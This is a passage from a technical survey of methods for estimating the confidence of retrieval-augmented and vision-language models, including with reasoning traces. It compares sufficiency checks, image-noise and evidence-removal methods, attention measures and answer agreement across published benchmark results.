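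Confidence in an answer can be nearly useless for judging whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. On NeoQA, which uses invented news so that models can't answer from memory, four methods that use a generated answer ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones only 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, where chance is 50%. Operators also can't rely on models to decline when the documents lack the answer. Chen and colleagues told twelve open models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of those questions.

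Withholding every answer based on insufficient passages would discard many correct ones. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Some answers came from memory, and others from guessing or from combining a partial passage with existing knowledge. They therefore trained a simple classifier on the sufficiency label and the model's self-reported confidence. On HotpotQA, this raised Gemma 27B's accuracy by more than 10% at low coverage, compared with using self-reported confidence alone. On MuSiQue, a harder set of questions that also require combining facts, adding the sufficiency label did not improve that model's accuracy.

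### Conflicting and unreliable sources

When two passages contradict each other, a support check can find support for both answers. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this problem from facts about invented companies. Each question comes with a correct document and others that are outdated, false or irrelevant. They ask the model whether each document contains enough information to answer the question, and score the document by the normalized probability of "yes". This can filter out irrelevant documents, but an outdated report also contains a complete answer, so choosing between it and a newer one requires other evidence, such as the documents' dates.

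Stated confidence doesn't reliably fall when sources conflict. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave models a correct passage, alone or with two passages supporting a wrong answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, the contradictory passages lowered the AUROC of stated confidence by 16.1% on average over two datasets, while average confidence stayed about the same. Irrelevant passages lowered AUROC by almost as much and raised average confidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that instructions to abstain also failed for small models when a passage contained a plausible wrong answer.

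Some models flag a source that contradicts what they learned in training. In 25.7% of cases in Abbas and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-14B gave the edited value but objected that the source looked wrong. The other five models did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Such objections could be a useful warning, but only about facts the model has already learned.

### Tests on models that reason over documents

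Few studies test confidence measures on models that reason over retrieved documents, and even fewer test claim-by-claim support checks. FRANQ's tests included no models trained to reason. The implicit answer conditioning that Welch and colleagues found in reasoned answers is likely to distort its token-probability scores. Reasoning traces also complicate comparisons with and without passages, because if a trace repeats the passages' content, that content can still influence the answer after the passages are removed from the input.

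Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2025) provide one of the few broad comparisons in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*. They tested five systems based on Qwen2.5-7B that alternate between reasoning and searching, using 500 questions from each of three datasets. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy from token probabilities | 0.488 |
| Semantic entropy, weighted by token probabilities | 0.575 |
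| Number of distinct meanings | 0.679 |
| Agreement among ten runs | 0.743 |
| Self-reported probability that the answer is true | 0.767 |
| R2C | 0.820 |

R2C, the paper's own method, measures agreement across runs while deliberately disturbing the search. Each extra run rewords a search query, tells the model that the documents found so far were unhelpful, or asks it to check its answer against the evidence. The score is the share of these runs that return to the original answer. R2C retrieved about 25 different documents per question, compared with 15 for ordinary agreement, which helped it better expose answers that depended on one particular search result. With three extra runs, it reached an AUROC of about 0.77, roughly what the other agreement methods reached with ten.

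Searching can also make a model more confident in its mistakes. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B answering from memory with versions that could search. On HotpotQA questions that every version got wrong, average stated confidence was 0.859 from memory, 0.911 with search and 0.967 in the version trained to search by reinforcement learning. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a search nearly always returns something, so the model gets no clear sign of failure. By contrast, running code can produce an error message, and confidence in wrong answers fell when the model used a code interpreter.

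Training can improve stated confidence, but some of the apparent gains are misleading. On Natural Questions, the search-trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.600. One reward for calibration raised the AUROC to 0.941 but cut accuracy from 43.1% to 22.3%. Another reward, which always favored a right answer over a wrong one, raised it only to 0.699 but also increased accuracy slightly, to 45.5%.

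## Testing whether an answer depends on the image

Unlike a document, an image contains no sentences to compare with the answer, so most tests of whether a vision-language model used the image alter it and check whether the answer changes. A reliable answer should stay the same after a slight alteration, such as faint noise. If the alteration hides the object the question is about, the model's confidence in its answer should fall, because the evidence is no longer visible.

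### Why every run can repeat one misreading

When a model answers the same question about the same image ten times, sampling varies the words, but every run uses the same encoding of the image. If that encoding strongly suggests the wrong object, every run will name that object, and agreement and semantic entropy will miss the error. In an example from *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a model calls a bag a pouch in every run, but after slight changes to the image, its answers include "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

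They tested this explanation on questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly in ViLP, a benchmark where the wording of a question suggests one answer but the correct answer, based on the image, is different. They measured how definite the image encoding was by passing each image vector through the layer that normally produces token probabilities and averaging the entropy of the results. Semantic entropy was high for the errors with the least definite encodings and low for those with the most definite ones. Adding noise to the image raised semantic entropy in the second group. The rise also appeared with a second model and a second benchmark, and was statistically significant in three of the four model-benchmark combinations. These comparisons cover only wrong answers, so they don't show whether the entropy of right answers stays low, which a confidence score also requires.

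A model may also answer wrongly when it has encoded the image well, because it gives the answer that usually goes with such a question, such as "orange" for the color of an orange that someone has painted blue. In *VAUQ*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested four common confidence measures, including semantic entropy and stated confidence, on ViLP. All four were much worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones when the image contradicted the expected answer than when it matched.

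### Blurring the image and rewording the question

*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) introduced the first widely used remedy. The method makes five increasingly blurred copies of the image, and a small language model rewords the question five times with increasing freedom. The mildest blur is paired with the mildest rewording, and so on up. The vision-language model answers each pair once. The method then groups the five answers by meaning, computes the entropy of the groups, and flags the original answer as a likely error if the entropy exceeds 1. With natural logarithms, this happens only if no three answers share a meaning. A split of 3, 1 and 1 has an entropy of 0.95, and a split of 2, 2 and 1 has 1.05.

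Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on four benchmarks and measured how often the detector was right to flag an answer or leave it unflagged. Their method beat ordinary semantic entropy in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, by between 0.2 and 20 percentage points. Detection accuracy depends on the threshold and on the model's accuracy, so it shows less about how well a method ranks answers than AUROC does. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, a detector that never flags anything is also right 90% of the time.

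The method was also sensitive to its settings. The table shows how often the flag was right for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet, a set of 218 questions that require several visual skills.

| Version | Flag correct |
|---|---|
| Neither blur nor rewording | 72.5% |
| Rewording only | 74.3% |
| Blur only | 77.1% |
| Both | 82.1% |
| Both, with a narrower range of blur | 74.3% |
| Both, with a larger model doing the rewording | 73.4% |

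In each of the last two rows, changing one setting removes most of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues compared these settings on the same questions they used to report the result, so 82.1% probably overstates how well the method would do on new questions.

### Altering only the image

Ta and colleagues object to rewording the question because it can change the answers for reasons unrelated to the image. They used an embedding model to measure how far rewording and image noise each moved an image-question pair. On A-OKVQA, whose questions combine an image with general knowledge, the average shift was 0.056 for rewording and 0.012 for image noise.

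They also checked whether the answers changed with the wording or with the image noise. Each model answered every wording with every noisy image, and the software grouped the answers by meaning. Suppose four wordings and four images give 16 answers, and each wording always gets its own answer whatever the noise. The answers then form four groups of four. Each group comes entirely from one wording, so its text purity is 100%, but only a quarter comes from any one image, so its image purity is 25%.

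On ViLP, average text purity was higher than image purity for all four models tested. The averages were 54.3% and 38.8% for Qwen2.5-VL, but closer for Gemma3, at 37.4% and 34.6%. Rewording therefore accounted for more of the variation than image noise did, at least at the strengths tested. The noise was deliberately faint, and stronger noise would presumably have accounted for more.

Visual Semantic Entropy keeps the question fixed. The model first answers with greedy decoding. It then answers ten more times, each time with a different noisy copy of the image. The software groups the ten answers by meaning and picks the most central answer in each group as its representative. The score is

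Uncertainty = Σ w_k w_j d(k, j)

with the sum running over all ordered pairs of different groups, where w_k is the share of answers in group k and d(k, j) is the distance in meaning between two representatives. Suppose six answers are "pouch", three are "bag" and one is "pocket". If every distance is 1, the score is 2 × (0.18 + 0.06 + 0.03) = 0.54, the chance that two answers drawn at random with replacement have different meanings. If "pouch" and "bag" are only 0.4 apart and the other two distances are 0.6, the score falls to 0.25. Despite its name, the measure is an average distance and not an entropy. Differences in wording within a group don't affect it, which avoids a weakness of scores that compare every pair of answers.

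The table gives the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy, then of Visual Semantic Entropy. VLMs Are Biased is a set of misleading images that can lead a model to answer from memory.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemma3 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 0.702 → 0.783 | 0.732 → 0.778 | 0.622 → 0.724 | 0.746 → 0.798 | 0.775 → 0.792 |
| OK-VQA | 0.758 → 0.767 | 0.703 → 0.715 | 0.685 → 0.749 | 0.790 → 0.799 | – |
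| MM-Vet | 0.716 → 0.781 | 0.722 → 0.778 | – | – | – |
| ViLP | 0.535 → 0.650 | 0.660 → 0.665 | – | – | – |
| VLMs Are Biased | 0.728 → 0.826 | 0.700 → 0.776 | – | – | – |

Visual Semantic Entropy beat every other method, including token probabilities, stated confidence and VL-Uncertainty, in all 15 combinations. The gain varied a lot. For Qwen2.5-VL it was largest on the two benchmarks built to mislead, as the theory predicts, but for Gemma3 on ViLP it was only 0.005.

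VL-Uncertainty did worse here than in its original tests. On A-OKVQA, OK-VQA and MM-Vet, its AUROC was below that of ordinary semantic entropy in eight of eleven combinations. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed threshold and different models, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that the original advantage depended partly on the test settings.

Most of the gain from Visual Semantic Entropy comes from adding noise to the image rather than from the new formula. When Ta and colleagues computed ordinary semantic entropy on answers to noisy images from A-OKVQA, its AUROC rose to 0.761 for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.775 for Gemma3 and 0.788 for Qwen3-VL. An engineer who already uses semantic entropy could get much of the benefit by adding noise to the image before each run.

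It is less clear that the noise specifically reveals doubt about the relevant object. Ta and colleagues located the objects named in the questions and answers of A-OKVQA and added noise only inside or only outside them. The AUROC was 0.791 with noise inside the objects, 0.752 with noise outside them, and 0.783 with noise over the whole image. The relevant region matters, but noise elsewhere was nearly as useful, so the method may partly detect answers that are unstable under any disturbance.

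### Removing the evidence

A changed answer is a sign of doubt in a noise test but reassuring in a removal test, because an answer that depends on the image should become less certain without it. Removal tests can also catch an error that noise tests miss. If a model says "orange" out of habit, a little noise won't change the answer, so the noise test won't flag it. Hiding the fruit won't change the answer either, which shows that the answer doesn't depend on the image.

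VAUQ, the method of Park and colleagues, keeps the answer fixed and computes the mean entropy of its tokens twice, once with the full image and once with the most relevant parts hidden. To find those parts, the software adds up the attention that the answer tokens pay to each patch of the image in the model's middle layers, then hides the patches with the most. The score is

Image information = H(hidden) − H(full)

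Uncertainty = H(full) − α × image information

where α sets how much weight the image gets. Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.2 with the full image, and α is 1. Hiding the relevant patches raises the first answer's entropy to 1.0 and the second's to 0.25. Their uncertainty scores are −0.60 and 0.15, so the second answer ranks as riskier even though the model looked equally sure of both.

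The table shows how the parts of the score performed on ViLP, as AUROCs.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, expected answer right | LLaVA-1.5-7B, expected answer wrong | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, expected answer right | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, expected answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.832 | 0.484 | 0.684 | 0.445 |
| Image information | 0.609 | 0.752 | 0.565 | 0.630 |
| Both combined | 0.836 | 0.704 | 0.681 | 0.601 |

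Image information was most useful when the image contradicted the expected answer, a case where entropy was useless. Image information did worse when the expected answer was right, probably because a model can answer such questions correctly without using the image. In the main comparison, which covered four models and four benchmarks, the combined score had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 cases.

VAUQ works better when it hides the patches relevant to the question. On a benchmark that marks the evidence for each question, its AUROC for LLaVA was 0.786 when it hid the marked region, 0.778 when it used attention to choose the patches, and 0.733 when it hid patches at random. The method is fast because it generates no extra answers. It took 0.73 seconds per question with LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy and 13.6 for VL-Uncertainty. But it requires token probabilities and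 attention weights, whereas the noise methods need only text.

*Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty* (2025) reports a similar result for a simpler test, which removes the visual evidence relevant to the question and measures how much the token probabilities change. On an adversarial version of OK-VQA, the test performed about as well as the best probability-based methods that don't need a model's internals, even when it used only the answer's first token.

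In *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026) average token entropy across the answer, giving more weight to tokens that depend heavily on the image, such as a color, than to function words. They measure this dependence by the change in token probabilities when the image is removed and by attention to the image. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, the weighting raised average AUROC over seven models from 0.642 to 0.684. Most of the gain came from attention, since weights based only on removing the image gave an AUROC of 0.638.

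### Confidence when video frames are missing

A model may not lower its confidence much when it has less to look at, so special tests may be needed. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. When the model saw only 6 frames of each video instead of up to 18, its average stated confidence fell from 0.832 to 0.804, and the median stayed at 0.9. The probability of the chosen option letter, measured in separate runs, also barely changed.

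| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average probability of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18, whole video | 82.4% | 0.871 |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 0.876 |
| 6, first half only | 77.3% | 0.861 |
| 6, second half only | 78.7% | 0.872 |

Removing two-thirds of the frames hardly lowered accuracy or confidence when the remaining six covered the whole video, so the model was right to stay confident. Ortiz concludes from this test that confidence does not track the available evidence, but the half-video rows are better evidence of the problem. When the model was given only the first half, accuracy fell by 5.1 points and the average probability by 1.0.

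Stated confidence also worked better for selective answering than the averages suggest. At a threshold of 0.71, the system answered 63.7% of the questions with the full set of frames and 53.7% with six, and the error rate among those answers stayed at about 9%. In Ortiz's own example of overconfidence, a question about two dogs, the model answered correctly with a confidence of 1.00, then incorrectly with a confidence of 0.70 when given fewer frames. The second confidence is just below the threshold, so the system would have withheld the wrong answer.

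### Altered images and reasoning traces

Zhang, Ta, Park, Hoche and their colleagues do not describe any tests on answers that follow a reasoning trace. Park and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens, and Ortiz's prompt forbade explanations. Readers therefore mostly have to infer how well these methods work on reasoning models.

The noise methods should carry over more easily. In each run, the model reasons about a different version of the image, so it can reach different conclusions, which a score based on final answers will reflect. The main obstacle is the compute needed to generate ten full traces.

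Tests that remove the image have the same problem as comparisons with and without retrieved passages. If the software hides the image only while scoring the answer, the reasoning trace still describes the image. The implicit answer conditioning that Welch and colleagues found can then make a correct answer look as if it didn't depend on the image. One way to avoid this is to measure how hiding the image affects the trace.

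Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, do this for the part of the trace that describes the image. They hide a random 80% of the image patches and measure how far the token probabilities of the description move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They then combine this with the description's mean token entropy:

Visual certainty = log(KL divergence) − log(entropy)

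If the divergence is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.25, visual certainty is 0.69. If the divergence is only 0.1, the model would have written much the same description without most of the image, and visual certainty falls to −0.92 at the same entropy. On 1,500 descriptions by Qwen3-VL-4B, visual certainty separated correct from incorrect descriptions with an AUROC of 0.746, better than VL-Uncertainty or agreement. Gemini 3 Pro judged which descriptions were correct, so the result concerns perception and not final answers.

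Xiao and colleagues use the score to train the model's stated confidence. The model describes the image and states a visual confidence, then reasons and states a reasoning confidence. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one (0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45). Training rewards right answers, an overall confidence that matches correctness, and a visual confidence that matches visual certainty. Over 13 benchmarks, the average AUROC of Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence rose from 0.524 to 0.763, compared with 0.694 for the best alternative. Splitting confidence in two didn't help by itself (0.682). Adding the visual certainty signal raised the AUROC to 0.751, and changing how training penalizes visually uncertain tokens raised it to 0.763.

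Training also made the model's confidence fall more when the images were removed. On DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the original model's average confidence fell from 0.926 with the images to 0.698 without them, while the trained model's fell from 0.834 to 0.218.

However, the trained model's stated confidence seems to depend little on the description it is supposed to rate. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the description in the trace with a substantially different one and left the image in place. The distribution of stated confidence barely changed for about 40% of examples with the original 4B model and for 82% to 90% with the trained one. When they hid the whole trace, confidence rose in both models.

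Both findings can be true if the trained model's confidence depends directly on the image and question. The confidence would then respond to a missing image but not to a false description. Such a score may still rank answers well, but high visual confidence is weak evidence that the description in a given trace is accurate.

### Attention to the image during reasoning

Another approach leaves the image unchanged and measures how much the model attends to it while reasoning. At each step, a model assigns attention weights to all the preceding tokens, including those that represent the image, and the weights add up to 1. Raghu and Pandev applied this approach to the three reasoning models whose entropy they had compared. Annotators drew boxes around the parts of the image needed to answer each of the study's 900 questions, which came from MathVista, HallusionBench and MMMU-Pro. Raghu and Pandev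 then measured attention at five points in each trace and two in the answer. In each model, they used the six layers whose attention best picked out the relevant region in a separate set of images.

Attention to the boxed regions fell in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, with average losses of 53% to 91% between the first reasoning token and the last answer token. Some decline is expected, because attention weights must add up to 1 and the text grows while the image stays the same size. The boxed regions also received only 1.5% to 3.9% of all attention at the start. In the two Qwen models, the boxed regions' share of image attention rose slightly, even though total image attention fell.

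A fall in attention to the image doesn't prove that a model has stopped using it. Once the model has written in its trace that an angle is 40 degrees, it can get the number from the text in later steps. A model can also attend to the right region and misread it. Raghu and Pandev acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that establishing cause would require intervening in the model. Removal tests come closer to such an intervention because they change what the model can see. VAUQ's results suggest that attention picks out relevant patches, but those results are for short answers without a trace.

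Low attention to the image was associated with errors on some benchmarks but not others. On HallusionBench, all three models attended less to the image over the course of their reasoning when they answered wrongly, by 0.75 to 1.05 standard deviations. On MathVista, attention started higher in wrong responses than in right ones and mostly ended lower, so there was no clear difference overall. Raghu and Pandev's explanation is that many mathematics problems require the image only at the start, because the model can read the values from a diagram and do the rest as algebra. A question about an altered map or a scientific figure may require the model to keep checking the image.

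The most worrying responses have low entropy and low attention to the image, because the model seems confident but is apparently no longer using the image. To test whether the combination is riskier than the two separate effects would predict, Raghu and Pandev fitted a formula for the odds of a right answer that included entropy, attention, length and the product of entropy and attention. On MMMU-Pro, the coefficient on the product was −0.41 for GLM-4.6V-Flash and −0.61 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The second value means that when entropy and attention are both one standard deviation below average, the odds of a right answer are about half what their separate effects would predict. The confidence intervals are wide, running from −1.36 to −0.14 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. On MathVista, the coefficients were close to zero or slightly positive.

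Because the relation differs between tasks, adding attention to a predictor based on entropy usually made it worse, and improved AUROC in only 4 of the 18 transfers between benchmarks. Raghu and Pandev therefore tried a narrower rule. The system first withholds answers with high entropy. It then withholds the 5% of remaining answers with the least attention to the image, and relaxes the entropy threshold until it again answers 90% of the questions.

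At best, this lowered the error rate among accepted answers by 1.9 percentage points, or about five fewer wrong answers out of 287 usable responses, for GLM on MMMU-Pro. The rule also helped GLM on HallusionBench (1.1 points) and Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking on MMMU-Pro (0.7 points), but it raised the error rate for all three models on MathVista, by 1.2 to 1.9 points. Overall, it helped in 6 of 18 cases and hurt in the other 12. Raghu and Pandev do not list Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on MMMU-Pro among the improvements, although it had the largest penalty for low entropy combined with low attention. An operator would have to know in advance which questions require the model to keep attending to the image, and they leave detecting such questions automatically to future work.

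## How the measures rank answers when models reason

Most of the studies described so far test one kind of measure at a time, but choosing between measures requires running them on the same questions, with and without reasoning. Welch and colleagues do this for vision-language models, comparing answer-token scores, the yes-no probe and agreement.

### Five vision-language models on four benchmarks

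Welch and colleagues ran Gemma3-4B-IT, InternVL3-9B, and Qwen3-VL-IT at 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered directly, then again with a prompt to think step by step. They also compared the 8B Qwen model's direct answers with those of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons without such a prompt. The four benchmarks were OK-VQA, MathVista, MMMU-Pro-Vision and Oxford-IIIT Pet. Oxford-IIIT Pet asks for the breed of a cat or dog and serves as a control, since naming a breed should take little reasoning.

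Agreement and Monte Carlo sequence entropy used ten runs per question. The main text describes the yes-no probe as an immediate question, but in the reasoning condition the model is prompted to explain its confidence step by step first, so a new reasoning trace can influence its yes-no answer.

The table gives the PRR of four scores, first without reasoning and then with prompted reasoning.

| Benchmark | Model | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy | Yes-no probe | Agreement |
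|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | Gemma3-4B | 0.498 → 0.200 | 0.521 → 0.219 | 0.511 → 0.504 | 0.475 → 0.283 |
| Pet breeds | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.735 → 0.205 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| Pet breeds | InternVL3-9B | 0.624 → 0.078 | 0.619 → 0.064 | 0.612 → 0.513 | 0.448 → 0.343 |
| Pet breeds | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.644 → 0.010 | 0.683 → 0.016 | 0.770 → 0.319 | 0.382 → 0.328 |
| OK-VQA | Gemma3-4B | 0.333 → 0.244 | 0.297 → 0.192 | 0.328 → 0.304 | 0.239 → 0.376 |
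| OK-VQA | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.510 → 0.174 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| OK-VQA | InternVL3-9B | 0.682 → 0.539 | 0.594 → 0.425 | 0.385 → 0.354 | 0.460 → 0.545 |
| OK-VQA | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.536 → 0.394 | 0.526 → 0.358 | 0.358 → 0.391 | 0.225 → 0.346 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Gemma3-4B | 0.118 → 0.036 | 0.129 → 0.039 | 0.077 → 0.122 | 0.016 → 0.088 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.479 → 0.376 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
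| MMMU-Pro-Vision | InternVL3-9B | 0.425 → 0.143 | 0.452 → 0.148 | 0.222 → 0.212 | 0.316 → 0.338 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.521 → 0.124 | 0.544 → 0.303 | 0.459 → 0.305 | 0.059 → 0.295 |
| MathVista | Gemma3-4B | 0.317 → 0.202 | 0.229 → 0.152 | 0.022 → 0.083 | 0.237 → 0.441 |
| MathVista | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.413 → 0.171 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |
| MathVista | InternVL3-9B | 0.747 → 0.153 | 0.689 → 0.124 | 0.487 → 0.450 | 0.532 → 0.699 |
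| MathVista | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.627 → 0.338 | 0.585 → 0.292 | 0.491 → 0.711 | 0.287 → 0.501 |

Without reasoning, agreement never had the highest PRR. With reasoning, the PRR of both answer-token scores fell in all sixteen rows, while that of agreement rose in all twelve rows outside pet breeds. Better accuracy can't fully explain the rise, because on OK-VQA reasoning lowered all four models' accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points and agreement still ranked their answers better.

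Reasoning affected the yes-no probe less predictably, raising its PRR in six rows and lowering it in ten. For the 32B model with reasoning, the probe had the best PRR on MathVista (0.711), but reasoning lowered its PRR on pet breeds from 0.770 to 0.319.

The model trained to reason showed a larger split between the measures. The next table compares Qwen3-VL-8B-IT answering directly with the Thinking version.

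| Benchmark | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy | Yes-no probe | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 → 0.120 | 0.735 → 0.086 | 0.709 → 0.538 | 0.525 → 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 → 0.110 | 0.510 → 0.065 | 0.465 → 0.190 | 0.436 → 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 → 0.357 | 0.479 → 0.403 | 0.380 → 0.112 | 0.107 → 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.432 → 0.011 | 0.413 → −0.056 | 0.473 → 0.291 | 0.345 → 0.767 |

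On MathVista, answer-token scores from the Thinking model did about as well as random rejection, while agreement reached its highest PRR in the study. The two versions also differ in training and in sampling settings, so reasoning may not explain the whole change.

### Exceptions to agreement's lead

Counting prompted and trained reasoning together, agreement had the highest PRR of the seven scores tested in only 10 of 20 cases.

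Pet breeds are the clearest exception. Agreement became a worse score for every model, and the yes-no probe beat it for all but the 32B model. A model may recognize a breed mostly at a glance, so describing the coat and ears could make the runs differ in ways that have little to do with whether the answer is correct. Welch and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Monte Carlo sequence entropy, which averages the answers' log-probabilities over the ten runs, beat agreement on MMMU-Pro-Vision with the Thinking model (0.556 against 0.455) and on OK-VQA with InternVL3-9B (0.566 against 0.545) and Qwen3-VL-32B (0.463 against 0.346). These are the only three cases where plain sequence probability kept a PRR above 0.35 with reasoning. Repeated sampling seems to help an answer-token score when the answer tokens are still somewhat uncertain after the reasoning trace.

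For the 32B model, the best measure depends on the metric. Welch and colleagues also report the Spearman rank correlation between each score and correctness, and agreement had the highest correlation on all four benchmarks. By PRR, agreement led only on pet breeds, by just 0.009.

Ties probably explain much of this, because many answers share agreement's highest value. Spearman correlation divides by the spread of the ranks, which ties reduce, so a score with many ties gets a higher correlation for the same share of correctly ordered pairs. For the 32B model on MathVista, the AUGRC formula implies an AUROC of about 0.81 for the yes-no probe and 0.78 for agreement, but agreement has the higher Spearman correlation, at 0.480 compared with 0.425. PRR, however, heavily penalizes errors at the top of the ranking, where agreement puts every wrong answer that all the samples share. Unanimous answers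 are also more likely from the 32B model because it sampled at a temperature of 0.7, compared with 1.0 for the 8B model.

### Calibration with reasoning

Welch and colleagues computed ECE, for which lower is better, for the three measures whose values run from 0 to 1. The table averages their results over the four prompted models, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Benchmark | Sequence probability | Yes-no probe | Agreement |
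|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.20 → 0.13 |
| OK-VQA | 0.21 → 0.31 | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.42 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.55 → 0.38 |
| MathVista | 0.21 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.26 | 0.29 → 0.16 |

Reasoning made sequence probability less well calibrated in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and made agreement better calibrated in all 16. Sequence probability had the lowest ECE in 13 combinations when models answered without reasoning, and agreement did when they reasoned.

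On pet breeds, agreement became better calibrated for all four models but ranked their answers worse. Some of the calibration gain elsewhere may come from better accuracy. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, the majority answer's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points, and agreement's ECE fell by 10.7. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, agreement was still far too high, with an average ECE of 0.38, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that an answer is right.

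### Agreement in text-only models

In tests on text-only models, reasoning had a less favorable effect on how well agreement ranks answers. The table shows agreement's AUROC in Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off.

| Model | Benchmarks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-8B | The other four, pooled | 0.869 | 0.805 |
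| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-32B | The other four, pooled | 0.893 | 0.830 |

Agreement was slightly worse with reasoning in all four rows, but the result is fragile, as Althoubi acknowledges. Agreement was better without reasoning on only three of the five benchmarks, and none showed a clear difference. When Althoubi combined all five, the gap was only about 0.01 at each size. Across the study's eight models, agreement was slightly better for the four that reason, with an average AUROC of 0.883 against 0.869 for the other four.

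Pooling benchmarks probably exaggerates the gaps of about 0.06. If agreement is low on AIME and high on MMLU-Pro, it can rank many pairs of answers correctly just by separating the harder benchmark from the easier one. This helps more when the two accuracies are far apart. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B was right in 19% of its runs on AIME and 76% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 72% and 83% with reasoning on. Pooling doesn't affect the smaller gaps on MATH-500.

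Del and colleagues instead compared the measures at equal token budgets. They ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, at high and low effort on mathematics, physics and psychology questions, and plotted AUROC against the number of tokens used. With the same number of tokens, agreement was much weaker at high effort, while stated confidence remained strong.

This comparison tests how best to use a fixed amount of compute more than how reasoning changes the signal. If a long trace takes as much compute as eight short ones, the compute for two long runs could produce sixteen short ones, which give a much finer measure of agreement. At high effort, agreement's AUROC on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro was 0.636 with two runs and 0.752 with eight. The matched-budget result is therefore a good reason not to use limited compute on a few long runs if the only aim is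 to measure agreement. It doesn't show that longer reasoning makes agreement a worse measure when the number of runs stays the same.

### Reconciling the two sets of results

The vision-language tests compare reasoning with no reasoning, while the text-only tests compare long reasoning with shorter reasoning. Without reasoning, the vision-language models wrote only an answer of a few tokens. In the text-only tests, Qwen3-8B still writes out its working with thinking off, and gpt-oss-20b still reasons at low effort.

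The AUGRC formula puts the results roughly on one scale. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, it implies that agreement's AUROC was about 0.64 without reasoning, 0.83 with prompted reasoning and 0.88 for the Thinking model. Althoubi's comparison on MATH-500 started at 0.95, which leaves little room for improvement. It is plausible that writing out some working makes agreement much more informative, and that longer reasoning has little further effect or makes agreement slightly less informative. This is an inference, because none of these studies ran one model with no working, short working and long working.

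A text-only test with a closed model gives it some support. Ding had GPT-4.1 mini answer GPQA-Diamond questions with a plain prompt and with a chain-of-thought prompt. The correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer rose from 0.26 with the plain prompt to 0.38 with chain of thought, though the evidence for that rise is borderline. On AIME, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.55 to 0.58.

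How much a model's answers vary without reasoning may also matter, because agreement can't rank answers if the model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question. If agreement was too high at every level, its average was about equal to accuracy plus ECE. On that assumption, average agreement on MMMU-Pro-Vision without reasoning was about 0.91 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.95 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 0.70 for InternVL3-9B. Reasoning raised agreement's PRR by 0.327 and 0.236 for the two Qwen models but by only 0.022 for InternVL. This pattern fits the explanation, but three models are too few to establish it.

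The vision-language results show no decline with longer reasoning. On MathVista, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B wrote about eight times as many reasoning tokens as the prompted version. Agreement's PRR was higher for the Thinking version on MathVista and two of the other three benchmarks. Differences in training between the two versions could hide a small decline.

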